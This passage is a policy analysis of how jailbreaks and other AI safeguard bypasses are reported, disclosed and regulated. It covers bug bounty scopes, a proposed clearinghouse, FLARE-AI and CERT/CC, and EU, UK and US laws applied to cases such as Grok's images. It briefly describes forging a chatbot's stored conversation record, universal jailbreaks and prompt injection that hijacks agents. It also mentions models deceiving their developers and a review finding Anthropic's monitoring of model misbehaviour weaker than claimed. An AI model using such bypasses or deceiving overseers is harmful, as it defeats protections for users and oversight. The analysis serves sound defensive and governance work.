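The plugin could go unrepaired even if each company followed its own rules. The model's developer could decline the report because the flaw is in someone else's software. Anthropic's policy excludes systems that other companies run, and Meta accepts reports of flaws in other companies' apps only under narrow conditions. The plugin's maker could decline it because the visitor altered only their own conversation and exposed nobody's data. xAI has excluded flaws that affect only the person exploiting them, and Google has given a similar reason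 for excluding jailbreaks. The developer's safety staff might still want to know about the dangerous instructions, but training a classifier to catch that reply would not stop the next visitor from forging the record.

A programme that accepts both kinds of report still has to decide how to classify this one. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, which sets the rules for a bounty run by Mozilla, classifies a problem as an application flaw if someone can use the model to make the application read, change or run something without permission. It classifies a problem as a jailbreak if it affects only what the model writes. The shop's case would probably count as a jailbreak, although the best repair is in the application.

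OpenAI has narrowed the gap for its own products. In March, OpenAI (2026) introduced a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that do not meet its definition of a security flaw, and its safety and security teams can pass reports to each other. The bounty covers some application-level manipulation, such as evading an account suspension or falsifying the signals OpenAI uses to decide how much to trust an account. Jailbreaks remain excluded, but OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A flaw that lets someone forge the conversation record in ChatGPT could qualify.

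OpenAI also accepts reports of prompt injection that hijacks another person's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. The threshold saves staff from investigating flukes. But a popular web page that hijacked a third of its visitors' agents would not qualify, though it could harm many people.

### Rules at five companies

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through separate programmes, mostly about biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that made GPT-5 answer all ten of its test questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) describes a similar, earlier campaign for ChatGPT's agent mode. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts reports all year from people the company has approved. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened another programme for jailbreaks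 that unlock the model's cybersecurity abilities.

Accounts of Google's rules differ. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a reward programme for AI flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes both jailbreaks and prompt injection, but Longpre and colleagues found that it accepts three of Google's four categories of prompt attack. The accounts probably differ because Google pays when an attack has a security consequence, such as changing another user's data, and sends reports of harmful content elsewhere. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also excluded harmful answers that were already available online.

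The following table compares the programmes. The terms of OpenAI's confidentiality agreement and Anthropic's cybersecurity programme are as AI Frontiers describes them.

| Programme | Jailbreaks | Payment | Publication and reports to other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology campaigns | Accepted from approved participants | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Agreement covers all findings, with no clear exception for other affected companies |
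| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted from approved participants if universal | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 cybersecurity programme | Accepted from anyone | None | Finder agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic and may tell other affected companies |
| Google's AI bounty | Excluded, but users can give feedback in the product | Up to $20,000 for flaws that qualify | Allows public disclosure, according to Longpre and colleagues |
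| Meta's bounty | Excluded unless they reveal a privacy or security problem | At least $500 if Meta pays a reward | Finder gives Meta reasonable time before telling anyone else |
| xAI's bounty | Excluded, but the safety team has taken reports by email | $250 to $20,000 for security flaws | No terms in xAI's published instructions |

Meta's *Terms & conditions* sets the company's waiting period. Meta also reserves the right to publish reports itself. xAI's email address for reporting jailbreaks appeared in instructions that expired in June 2026. By November, the company's security page, *Trust & Security*, used the new name SpaceXSI and mentioned only the bounty for security flaws.

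Anthropic's disclosure rules differ greatly between programmes. In its bounty for software flaws, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But someone who earns $35,000 for a biological jailbreak needs Anthropic's permission to warn Google that the same method works on Gemini. Jailbreaks often transfer between companies' models, so this rule could leave Gemini exposed for longer.

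AI Frontiers attributes the more open cybersecurity programme to pressure on Anthropic after the government restricted Fable 5. That may be part of the reason, but cybersecurity also differs from biology. Publishing a software flaw found by a jailbroken model can help defenders repair it, while publishing dangerous biological instructions has no comparable benefit and cannot be undone. This is a good reason to keep the instructions secret, but it does not justify permanently banning descriptions of a jailbreak that no longer works.

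### Objections to permanent secrecy

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI wrote the AI Frontiers article in August 2026. They object that many companies have no channel for reporting jailbreaks, that the main paid channels require indefinite secrecy, and that companies grade reports by criteria outsiders can't read. They propose keeping prompts and harmful output confidential but letting finders describe a problem in general terms once the company fixes it or a deadline passes. Finders could also tell governments and other affected companies. Developers would publish their grading criteria, and ideally an independent expert would hear appeals.

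Both authors have a stake in the matter. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation tests models for governments and for developers, including OpenAI, so it could gain work or influence if outside assessment expanded. Their experience also gives them a better knowledge of the existing channels than most critics have.

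Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a public form for universal biological jailbreaks in January 2026, so it is slightly overstated to claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction. But Anthropic did not promise there that it would reply, fix the problem or let the finder publish.

Companies have a good reason to want some secrecy. Attackers can copy a jailbreak as soon as it becomes public, and if it works on several companies' models, it remains useful until the slowest company blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep a temporary embargo, but they worry that indefinite secrecy prevents officials and the public from learning how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies respond. It may also drive away capable testers, some of whom publish their jailbreaks on social media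 instead. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal and includes critical comments on a technology forum about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5.

Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI once made a similar argument. In its 2024 rules on Bugcrowd, a platform that manages bounties, it said that model safety problems were not discrete bugs it could fix directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples.

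Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique almost completely within weeks, but small changes were enough to get past OpenAI's new image safeguards. Google is therefore right that it cannot promise a complete repair by a fixed date. It could also reasonably refuse to pay for every paraphrase of the same jailbreak. Neither point justifies turning reports away. Even OpenAI's 2024 rules had a separate form for model safety problems, so that its researchers could use the reports.

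Google collects feedback inside its products, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found this system unsuitable for reporting serious jailbreaks. A user can mark a single response as unsafe but can't explain the method that produced it or find out what Google did about the report.

An open channel would also take a lot of work to run. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme for widely used software, had temporarily stopped taking submissions because AI-generated reports were a growing problem. Anthropic's software bounty lets staff close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical. Jailbreak reports would be harder to filter, because staff may have to replay each jailbreak many times and ask a weapons expert whether the answers are accurate.

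Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies also ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, since a written record could help prove a company knew about a danger. Legal scholars have warned about this incentive. But the article gives no example of a company that ignored a jailbreak for this reason, and from outside, such a company would look much like one with an overworked safety team.

### The proposed clearinghouse

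In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work. A researcher with a universal jailbreak would send it one report. The clearinghouse would confirm the researcher's identity, grade the jailbreak against a common standard with help from specialists, and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. The companies would then have a limited time to fix the problem, after which the researcher could publish, receive credit and collect a bounty paid by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how serious they were and how long they took to fix.

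A clearinghouse would stop developers from judging their own failures in private, and would spare the person who finds a flaw from negotiating with each company separately. But it would hold working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. Longpre and colleagues warn of the same danger in any central store of unfixed flaws.

Deadlines would also be harder to enforce than for software. When a software company misses one, publication lets its customers protect themselves, such as by turning off the affected program. The public has no similar defence against a stranger with a jailbroken model. If a chatbot company missed its deadline, the clearinghouse would have to either publish the method, which would help attackers, or stay silent, which would reward the company for being slow. It could partly avoid this problem by publishing the company's name and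 the severity score without the method.

Companies might not join voluntarily. Those that paid for the bounties could threaten to leave over an embarrassing score, and after the withdrawal of Fable 5, some might not want governments to hear about a jailbreak before the company had assessed it. Frontier Model Forum members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already have an agreement to share information, but the Forum does not publish how much they use it. 0DIN's bounty covers models from many companies, so an outside organisation can take in jailbreak reports for more than one developer.

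### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

The software industry has had an organisation like the proposed clearinghouse since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It receives reports of flaws, contacts the affected companies and helps them agree on a publication date. FLARE-AI, which researchers from several American universities released in July 2026, connects people who find AI flaws to this process.

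FLARE-AI is an online form that turns answers from someone who has found a flaw into a report that other organisations' software can read. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but the finder can fill in up to 30. The finder can keep the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI does not normally store a copy, which avoids creating a central collection for attackers to steal.

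FLARE-AI does not accept reports of flaws involving child sexual abuse material and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities. Possessing such material can be a crime even when someone wants to use it as evidence. Few of the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues studied gave any guidance on such material, although image generators such as Grok's can produce it.

When a report reaches CERT/CC, its staff review it with the institute's AI security team. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the staff can then contact every affected company, assign the flaw a public identification number and publish a notice about it. In the case of the shoe shop's forged record, CERT/CC could warn the plugin's maker and look for the same weakness in other plugins, while the model's developer could receive the same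 report and examine the dangerous output. The process is less suited to a jailbreak that depends only on wording, because the numbering system was designed for flaws in particular pieces of software.

It is too early to know how much FLARE-AI will help. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. These sessions helped the designers fix confusing questions, but did not measure whether companies receive more reports or repair flaws faster. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the website as a demonstration. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but neither FLARE-AI nor CERT/CC can make them repair anything. Reports required by law need a separate process.

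### What companies disclose, and what they may withhold

Developers publish some failures themselves. A new model's system card can include weaknesses that outsiders would struggle to measure, such as how often GPT-6 Astra's refusals failed when its outer safeguards were off. But the developer chooses which tests to report, and a card written for the release cannot cover bypasses that people find later.

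Companies describe later failures in incident reports, which vary widely in detail. xAI named the instructions it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, but OpenAI did not publicly explain which of its checks had missed Mindgard's images. Companies have good reason to withhold working prompts and exact filter thresholds, but it is harder to justify withholding when a failure was reported, when it was repaired, or how many harmless users the repair affected.

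In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outside assessors internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

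OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed area of work. They can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Gleave sits on METR's board, so he is connected to this kind of assessment as well as to FAR.AI's.

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, also published in October 2026, shows how much withheld material can matter. The review concerned misbehaviour by the models themselves, not bypasses by users. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

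## What can regulators require after a failure?

Regulators with the right legal powers can demand evidence, test a product, require incident reports, order repairs and impose fines, all without the company's agreement. METR, by contrast, could examine the examples missing from Anthropic's public risk report only because Anthropic agreed. The powers a regulator can use after a bypass depend on what failed, who runs it and what harm followed.

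| Law | Who enforces it | Whom it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | Developers of models that can do a wide range of tasks | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, ban on AI systems that make sexual abuse images | The Commission or a national authority, depending on the product | Companies that put such systems on the market, and deployers that use them for this purpose | Since 2 December 2026 |
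| EU Digital Services Act (DSA), duties for the largest platforms | European Commission | X and other platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | For X, since August 2023 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Services where users share content, search services and pornography services | Illegal-content duties since 17 March 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Developers of the most advanced models | Since 1 January 2026 |
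| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | Large developers of such models | From 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act's strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

### Demanding information

Under the AI Act, the Commission can request documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model, and the developer must not give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. After a bypass, a request could cover test results and internal records that outside testers never see. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* invites complaints from companies that have built an AI system on someone else's model and believe the model's developer has broken the Act. The maker of the shoe shop's chat plugin could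 complain if the developer had withheld information that the Act entitles the plugin maker to, but not simply because the two disagreed about a jailbreak.

In Britain, Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information in the week after it opened its investigation of Grok's images. A company that answers late, inaccurately or incompletely can expect a fine. Ofcom has also demanded answers from xAI, which it was not formally investigating.

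The DSA requires the largest platforms to send the Commission some information without being asked. Each must assess the risks of its service every year, and again before it adds a feature that would have a critical impact on those risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk, although X had built it into the platform. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a low risk. X's discussion of protecting children was mostly about checking users' ages, which does little to protect children whose photographs adults ask Grok to alter.

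Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave a chatbot out of their risk reports by treating it as a separate product. This matters for any bypass that depends on the application, because a report on the social network alone would omit the component that failed.

### Testing a system

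Regulators who doubt a company's answers can sometimes run their own tests. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer has complied with the Act, if the documents the Office requested were insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Before requesting access, the AI Office may ask the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

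Article 92 allows much more access than GAO had when it covertly tested four chatbots, but it concerns the model. An evaluation through an API could show that a model gives dangerous answers without showing that a website lets visitors forge the conversation record. To find that flaw, the testers would also need to examine the application.

Ofcom instead tested the product as a user would. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes, Ofcom announced a behavioural audit of X and of Grok on X in February and March 2026. Its researchers were to use Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices. Ofcom would also need X's records to establish which internal check had failed.

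Testing whether a system will produce sexual images of children creates a legal problem, because a successful test may produce illegal material. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, states in its explanatory text that its ban on such systems should not prevent legitimate safety testing where national law provides a defence for it. Because that defence depends on the country, not every volunteer researcher may run these tests.

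### Requiring an incident report

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 55 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, sets no number of days. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, does. Companies that follow it should make an initial report within:

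- two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, which contains these deadlines. The Commission has also published a standard form for the reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

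The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms, including death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A bypass that leads to none of the harms the Act lists is not a serious incident, however dangerous the chatbot's answer was.

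California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for most harms. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single event. The law also covers theft of a model or loss of control over it if someone is hurt, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but none of these categories includes an ordinary jailbreak.

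New York's RAISE Act requires a report within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered some critical failures of a developer's controls if they clearly increased the risk of severe harm, even before any harm occurred. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, so New York is also unlikely to require developers to report a jailbreak found by a researcher.

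The following table applies the definitions to four bypasses, assuming that each involves a model advanced enough for the law to cover.

| Bypass | Reportable under the EU AI Act? | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer forges the conversation record and gets an unpublished discount on shoes | No | No |
| Researchers jailbreak a model into finding software flaws, but nobody uses the flaws | No, because no listed harm followed | No |
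| A chatbot makes sexual images of real people without their consent | Probably, because of the effect on their rights and possibly their health | No |
| A jailbroken chatbot helps someone kill one person | Yes, if the answer contributed to the death | Probably not, because the harm is below the threshold for a catastrophe |

The DSA and the Online Safety Act rely mainly on risk assessments and removing illegal content. The duties the Commission and Ofcom are enforcing in their Grok cases do not require X to notify them each time someone gets past a safeguard.

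Mandatory reporting therefore misses many of the failures most useful to know about. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, neither the EU nor California would have required Anthropic to report it, although officials in Washington thought it serious enough to restrict the model. The EU code partly fills this gap. Signatories should update a model's risk report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, and a universal jailbreak could be such a reason.

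Lawmakers have some reason to keep the reporting threshold high, because people constantly find new wordings that get past safety layers, and a regulator that received a report about each one would learn little from most of them. A narrower duty could cover any universal jailbreak for weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks, even if nobody had used it. This would produce far fewer reports and give regulators a chance to act before an attack.

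### Ordering a repair or withdrawal

Under *Article 93* of the Act, the Commission can ask a developer to fix a model, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it if the model breaks the Act's rules or creates a systemic risk. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine. To require safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must first have a serious and substantiated concern based on an evaluation under Article 92. The developer can also propose its own fixes during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter.

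The United States has no equivalent procedure for a jailbreak. The government restricted Fable 5 through export controls, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes as the first known use of those controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons. California's SB 53 provides for financial penalties but does not give the state's attorney general a similar power to withdraw a model.

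In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court for business disruption measures, which can require payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a platform, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that these orders are for the most serious continuing violations, and that a court must find them proportionate and necessary to prevent significant harm. Blocking X would cut British users off from the public @Grok account, but also from everything else on the platform. Ofcom does not expect to apply for these orders routinely, partly because of their effect on freedom of expression.

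A company can begin a less drastic repair while it is still contesting a decision. In December 2025 the Commission fined X for breaches of the DSA that did not concern Grok's images. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct those breaches, and in September X was still asking a court to annul the fine.

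### The EU ban on sexual abuse image generators

In most of these laws, safety layers are one part of a broader duty to manage risk, but the July amendment to the AI Act makes the legality of some products depend on them. Since 2 December 2026, the amendment has banned AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of identifiable people's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material.

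A company that markets an AI system breaks the ban if making this material is the system's purpose. It can also break the ban with a general image generator if all of the following are true:

1. The prohibited output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
2. Producing it does not require significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that the company observes or learns of from others.

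The amendment's explanatory text lists safeguards such as careful selection of training data, refusal training, classifiers on requests and outputs, restrictions on use, and ways to detect and report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The company must account for ways around its safeguards that it could reasonably have foreseen.

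Under this test, a company could not defend itself just by pointing to terms of use that prohibited the images. Reuters' finding that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the requests that Grok accepted would be good evidence of the state of the art. Reports from outsiders would also have more force than under a voluntary disclosure programme. If a tester such as Mindgard showed that changing a few words still produced intimate images of real people, the company would have to take reasonable steps to fix the problem.

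The ban is less clear about manipulation of the application. Editing the stored conversation in a browser may be easy, so the company probably could not excuse the result as a significant technical modification. Retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals probably would count as one. The software that Storm-2139 allegedly built around stolen access keys falls somewhere between the two, and the ban is too new for a court to have decided such a case.

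Many of Grok's images would also fall outside the ban, which does not cover realistic, partly nude pictures of adults unless they reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. An unwanted edit that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini would generally be lawful under this provision, though it may break other laws. AI Forensics' count of people in minimal clothing does not show how many of the images exposed intimate parts.

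The ban is narrower still for deployers, who break it only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately, so criminal law has to deal with them. Ofcom notes that creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent became illegal in the UK on 6 February 2026.

The AI Office generally enforces the ban when a chatbot is made by the company that developed its model or by another company in the same group. The Commission also has authority over systems embedded in the largest platforms. National authorities handle most other cases, such as a small "nudify" app built on another company's model.

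Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new ban when it had yet to enforce the DSA against Grok. The criticism of slow enforcement is fair, but the two laws cover different products. The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms with very large audiences, whereas the ban also covers small apps and separate chatbot websites such as Grok's.

### Imposing a fine

The maximum fines differ greatly. The last column shows the maximum for an imaginary company with €10 billion in annual worldwide turnover, assuming all of that turnover counts towards the fine.

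| Law | Maximum fine | Ceiling for the imaginary company |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | €1 billion |
| EU ban on sexual abuse image generators | €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is greater | €700 million |
| Digital Services Act | 6% of turnover | €600 million |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is greater | €300 million |
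| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The same |

The figures for the EU ban come from *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a guide to the Act. California's penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million penalty is small for a company of that size, unless the state proves many violations. The law also penalises a developer for breaking its own published safety plan. If a company promised a particular classifier in its plan but quietly turned it off for some customers, the state might have a case even if nobody was hurt.

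Fines can be far below the maximum and take years. The Commission fined X €120 million after a two-year investigation, mainly over blue checkmarks that it considered deceptive. This was the first fine under the DSA. In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge at the EU's General Court, as Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine. Regulators therefore have to consider whether a decision about a chatbot will withstand a legal challenge from the company and pressure from its government.

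### The official cases over Grok's images

None of the main regulators had reached a final decision on Grok's sexualised images by early December 2026. The cases concern different duties, so a company could win one and lose another.

| Authority and target | Duty at issue | Latest public step |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, X | Assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to the platform, and report on them beforehand | Investigation opened 26 January 2026, still undecided on 3 December |
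| Ofcom, X | Assess the risk of illegal content, protect users from it and remove it quickly | Investigation opened 12 January 2026, narrowed on 14 October |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), X and xAI | Process personal data lawfully and with appropriate safeguards | Investigation opened 3 February 2026 |
| California attorney general, xAI | Comply with state laws on sexual images made without consent and images of child abuse | Investigation opened 14 January 2026, letter demanding that xAI stop sent two days later |

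The European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised". This is stronger than a complaint from the public, but it is not a finding that X broke the law. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* notes that opening a case does not determine its outcome.

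The next stage would be a preliminary finding, in which the Commission sets out what it thinks the company did wrong and lets the company reply. In a different case, against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, the Commission reached that stage on 3 December, more than two and a half years after it opened proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta can examine the evidence before any decision or fine. If the Grok case took as long as the one that led to X's fine, a decision would come in early 2028.

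Ofcom has published the nearest thing to a finding about a safety layer on X, but it concerns an age check rather than Grok's edits. Ofcom found that some accounts X had not confirmed as belonging to adults could still open pornography behind the check, though only under specific conditions. X corrected this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the parts of its investigation about protecting children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had broken those rules. It is still investigating whether X protected people from illegal content, including intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

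Ofcom's authority over Grok under the Online Safety Act varies by version. A chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot makes. Ofcom can investigate images that people share on X, but it concluded in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It could consider only whether that service needed age checks for pornography.

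The same prompt and picture can therefore fall within or outside Ofcom's powers, depending on the application around the model. The ICO's case partly fills this gap because it covers both X and xAI, and both the development and use of Grok. The ICO is also directly examining whether the companies had appropriate safeguards against harmful edits made from personal data, so its case may eventually reveal more about Grok's safety layers than Ofcom's.

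California's letter is a demand based on the attorney general's view of the law, and a court would have to decide whether xAI acted illegally. Vergnolle cites claims from private lawsuits that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and failed to install "industry-standard guardrails", and a press report that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. If true, these claims would help explain the failure, but they remain allegations, so Vergnolle's conclusion that xAI removed its safeguards or never built them is plausible but not established.

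### CNAS's proposals

The dispute over Fable 5 led the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to propose a permanent government process for handling jailbreaks. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) appeared on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Its four recommendations would give most of the work to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA).

The agencies would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They would also receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variants on other companies' models, share the results within government and decide what could safely be made public. They would then judge how severe each jailbreak was, and the government would choose a proportionate response, from a simple repair to identity checks or withdrawal of the model.

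CNAS's severity scale has four parts:

| Part | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Works for one request | Works for many requests in several fields |
| Depth | Works for a single exchange | Works throughout a long task in which the model takes actions |
| Unlocks | Gives mild or already available help | Gives help that could cause severe harm and is otherwise unavailable |
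| Diffusion | One skilled team can use it | Anyone can copy a published prompt |

The scale resembles Anthropic's draft but adds depth as a component, which is useful because a jailbreak that lasts through hours of automated work can do things that a single answer cannot. CNAS also keeps the components separate rather than combining them into one score, so officials could record that a jailbreak was very dangerous but known to only one team without deciding how much one fact offsets the other.

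Testing each jailbreak on other companies' models would show when several companies shared a weakness. It would also be clearly better than letting the affected developer choose the comparison, as Anthropic did in June.

The CNAS proposal does not specify what officials should do before the results arrive. In June, the government acted within days, but the technical review took about two weeks. A permanent team might work faster, but officials would still need a rule for the interval, such as a temporary restriction on the ability in question. The proposal also does not specify what would oblige a company to submit a jailbreak, or what law would authorise the government to withdraw a model. Without such powers, the process would depend on cooperation until a crisis, when officials might use export controls again.

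The NSA has the expertise to judge a cyberattack, but researchers and foreign companies may not trust it with a working jailbreak, or with the decision about when to publish, because it also collects foreign intelligence and can have its own uses for unpublished software flaws. This problem would be smaller if CAISI received the reports and consulted the NSA only on severe cases.

### Mandatory standards for safety layers that can fail

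CNAS argues that every model is vulnerable in principle. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. More examples can make it more accurate, but no finite set will make it correct for every possible request. As practical evidence, CNAS cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026.

This is a good argument against a law that punishes a company for every bypass. Such a law would make it risky to offer almost any chatbot, and companies might respond by blocking many harmless requests or by not recording their failures.

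Britain's Online Safety Act requires "proportionate" measures and the new EU ban requires "reasonable and adequate" ones, so neither law requires perfect protection. CNAS accepts that good defences can make bypasses much harder to find. It cites tests that Anthropic reported in January 2026, in which about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours produced no universal jailbreak.

An imperfect safety layer can prevent much harm when the number of requests is large. If users made three million requests for abusive images and the safeguards stopped 99.9% of them, 3,000 would still get through, which would be terrible for the people shown but much better than three million. The same rate may be inadequate for instructions that could help someone start an epidemic, because one success could be enough. A standard should therefore set different targets for different harms and test safeguards against repeated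 attempts as well as single requests.

Flexible words like "reasonable" leave companies unsure in advance what they must do. Tying the requirement to the state of the art helps, but if the whole industry has weak safeguards, matching competitors will be easy. Detailed technical standards could set an independent minimum, but they are slow to write. For models with systemic risk, companies can rely on the EU's code of practice until a European standard is published, so a voluntary document currently provides much of the detail behind a legal duty.

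The objection that safety layers always fail applies much less to the application than to the model. No developer can promise that a model will refuse every harmful request, however it is worded, but a chatbot company can store the conversation record where users cannot edit it and use digital fingerprints to detect changes. A regulator could require these protections and check that they work. It could also require companies to apply the same restrictions to every version of a chatbot, record what each classifier decided, and repeat an attack after fixing the flaw it exploited. For jailbreaks that depend on wording, the regulator would have to rely on measured success rates and on how quickly the company responds to reports.
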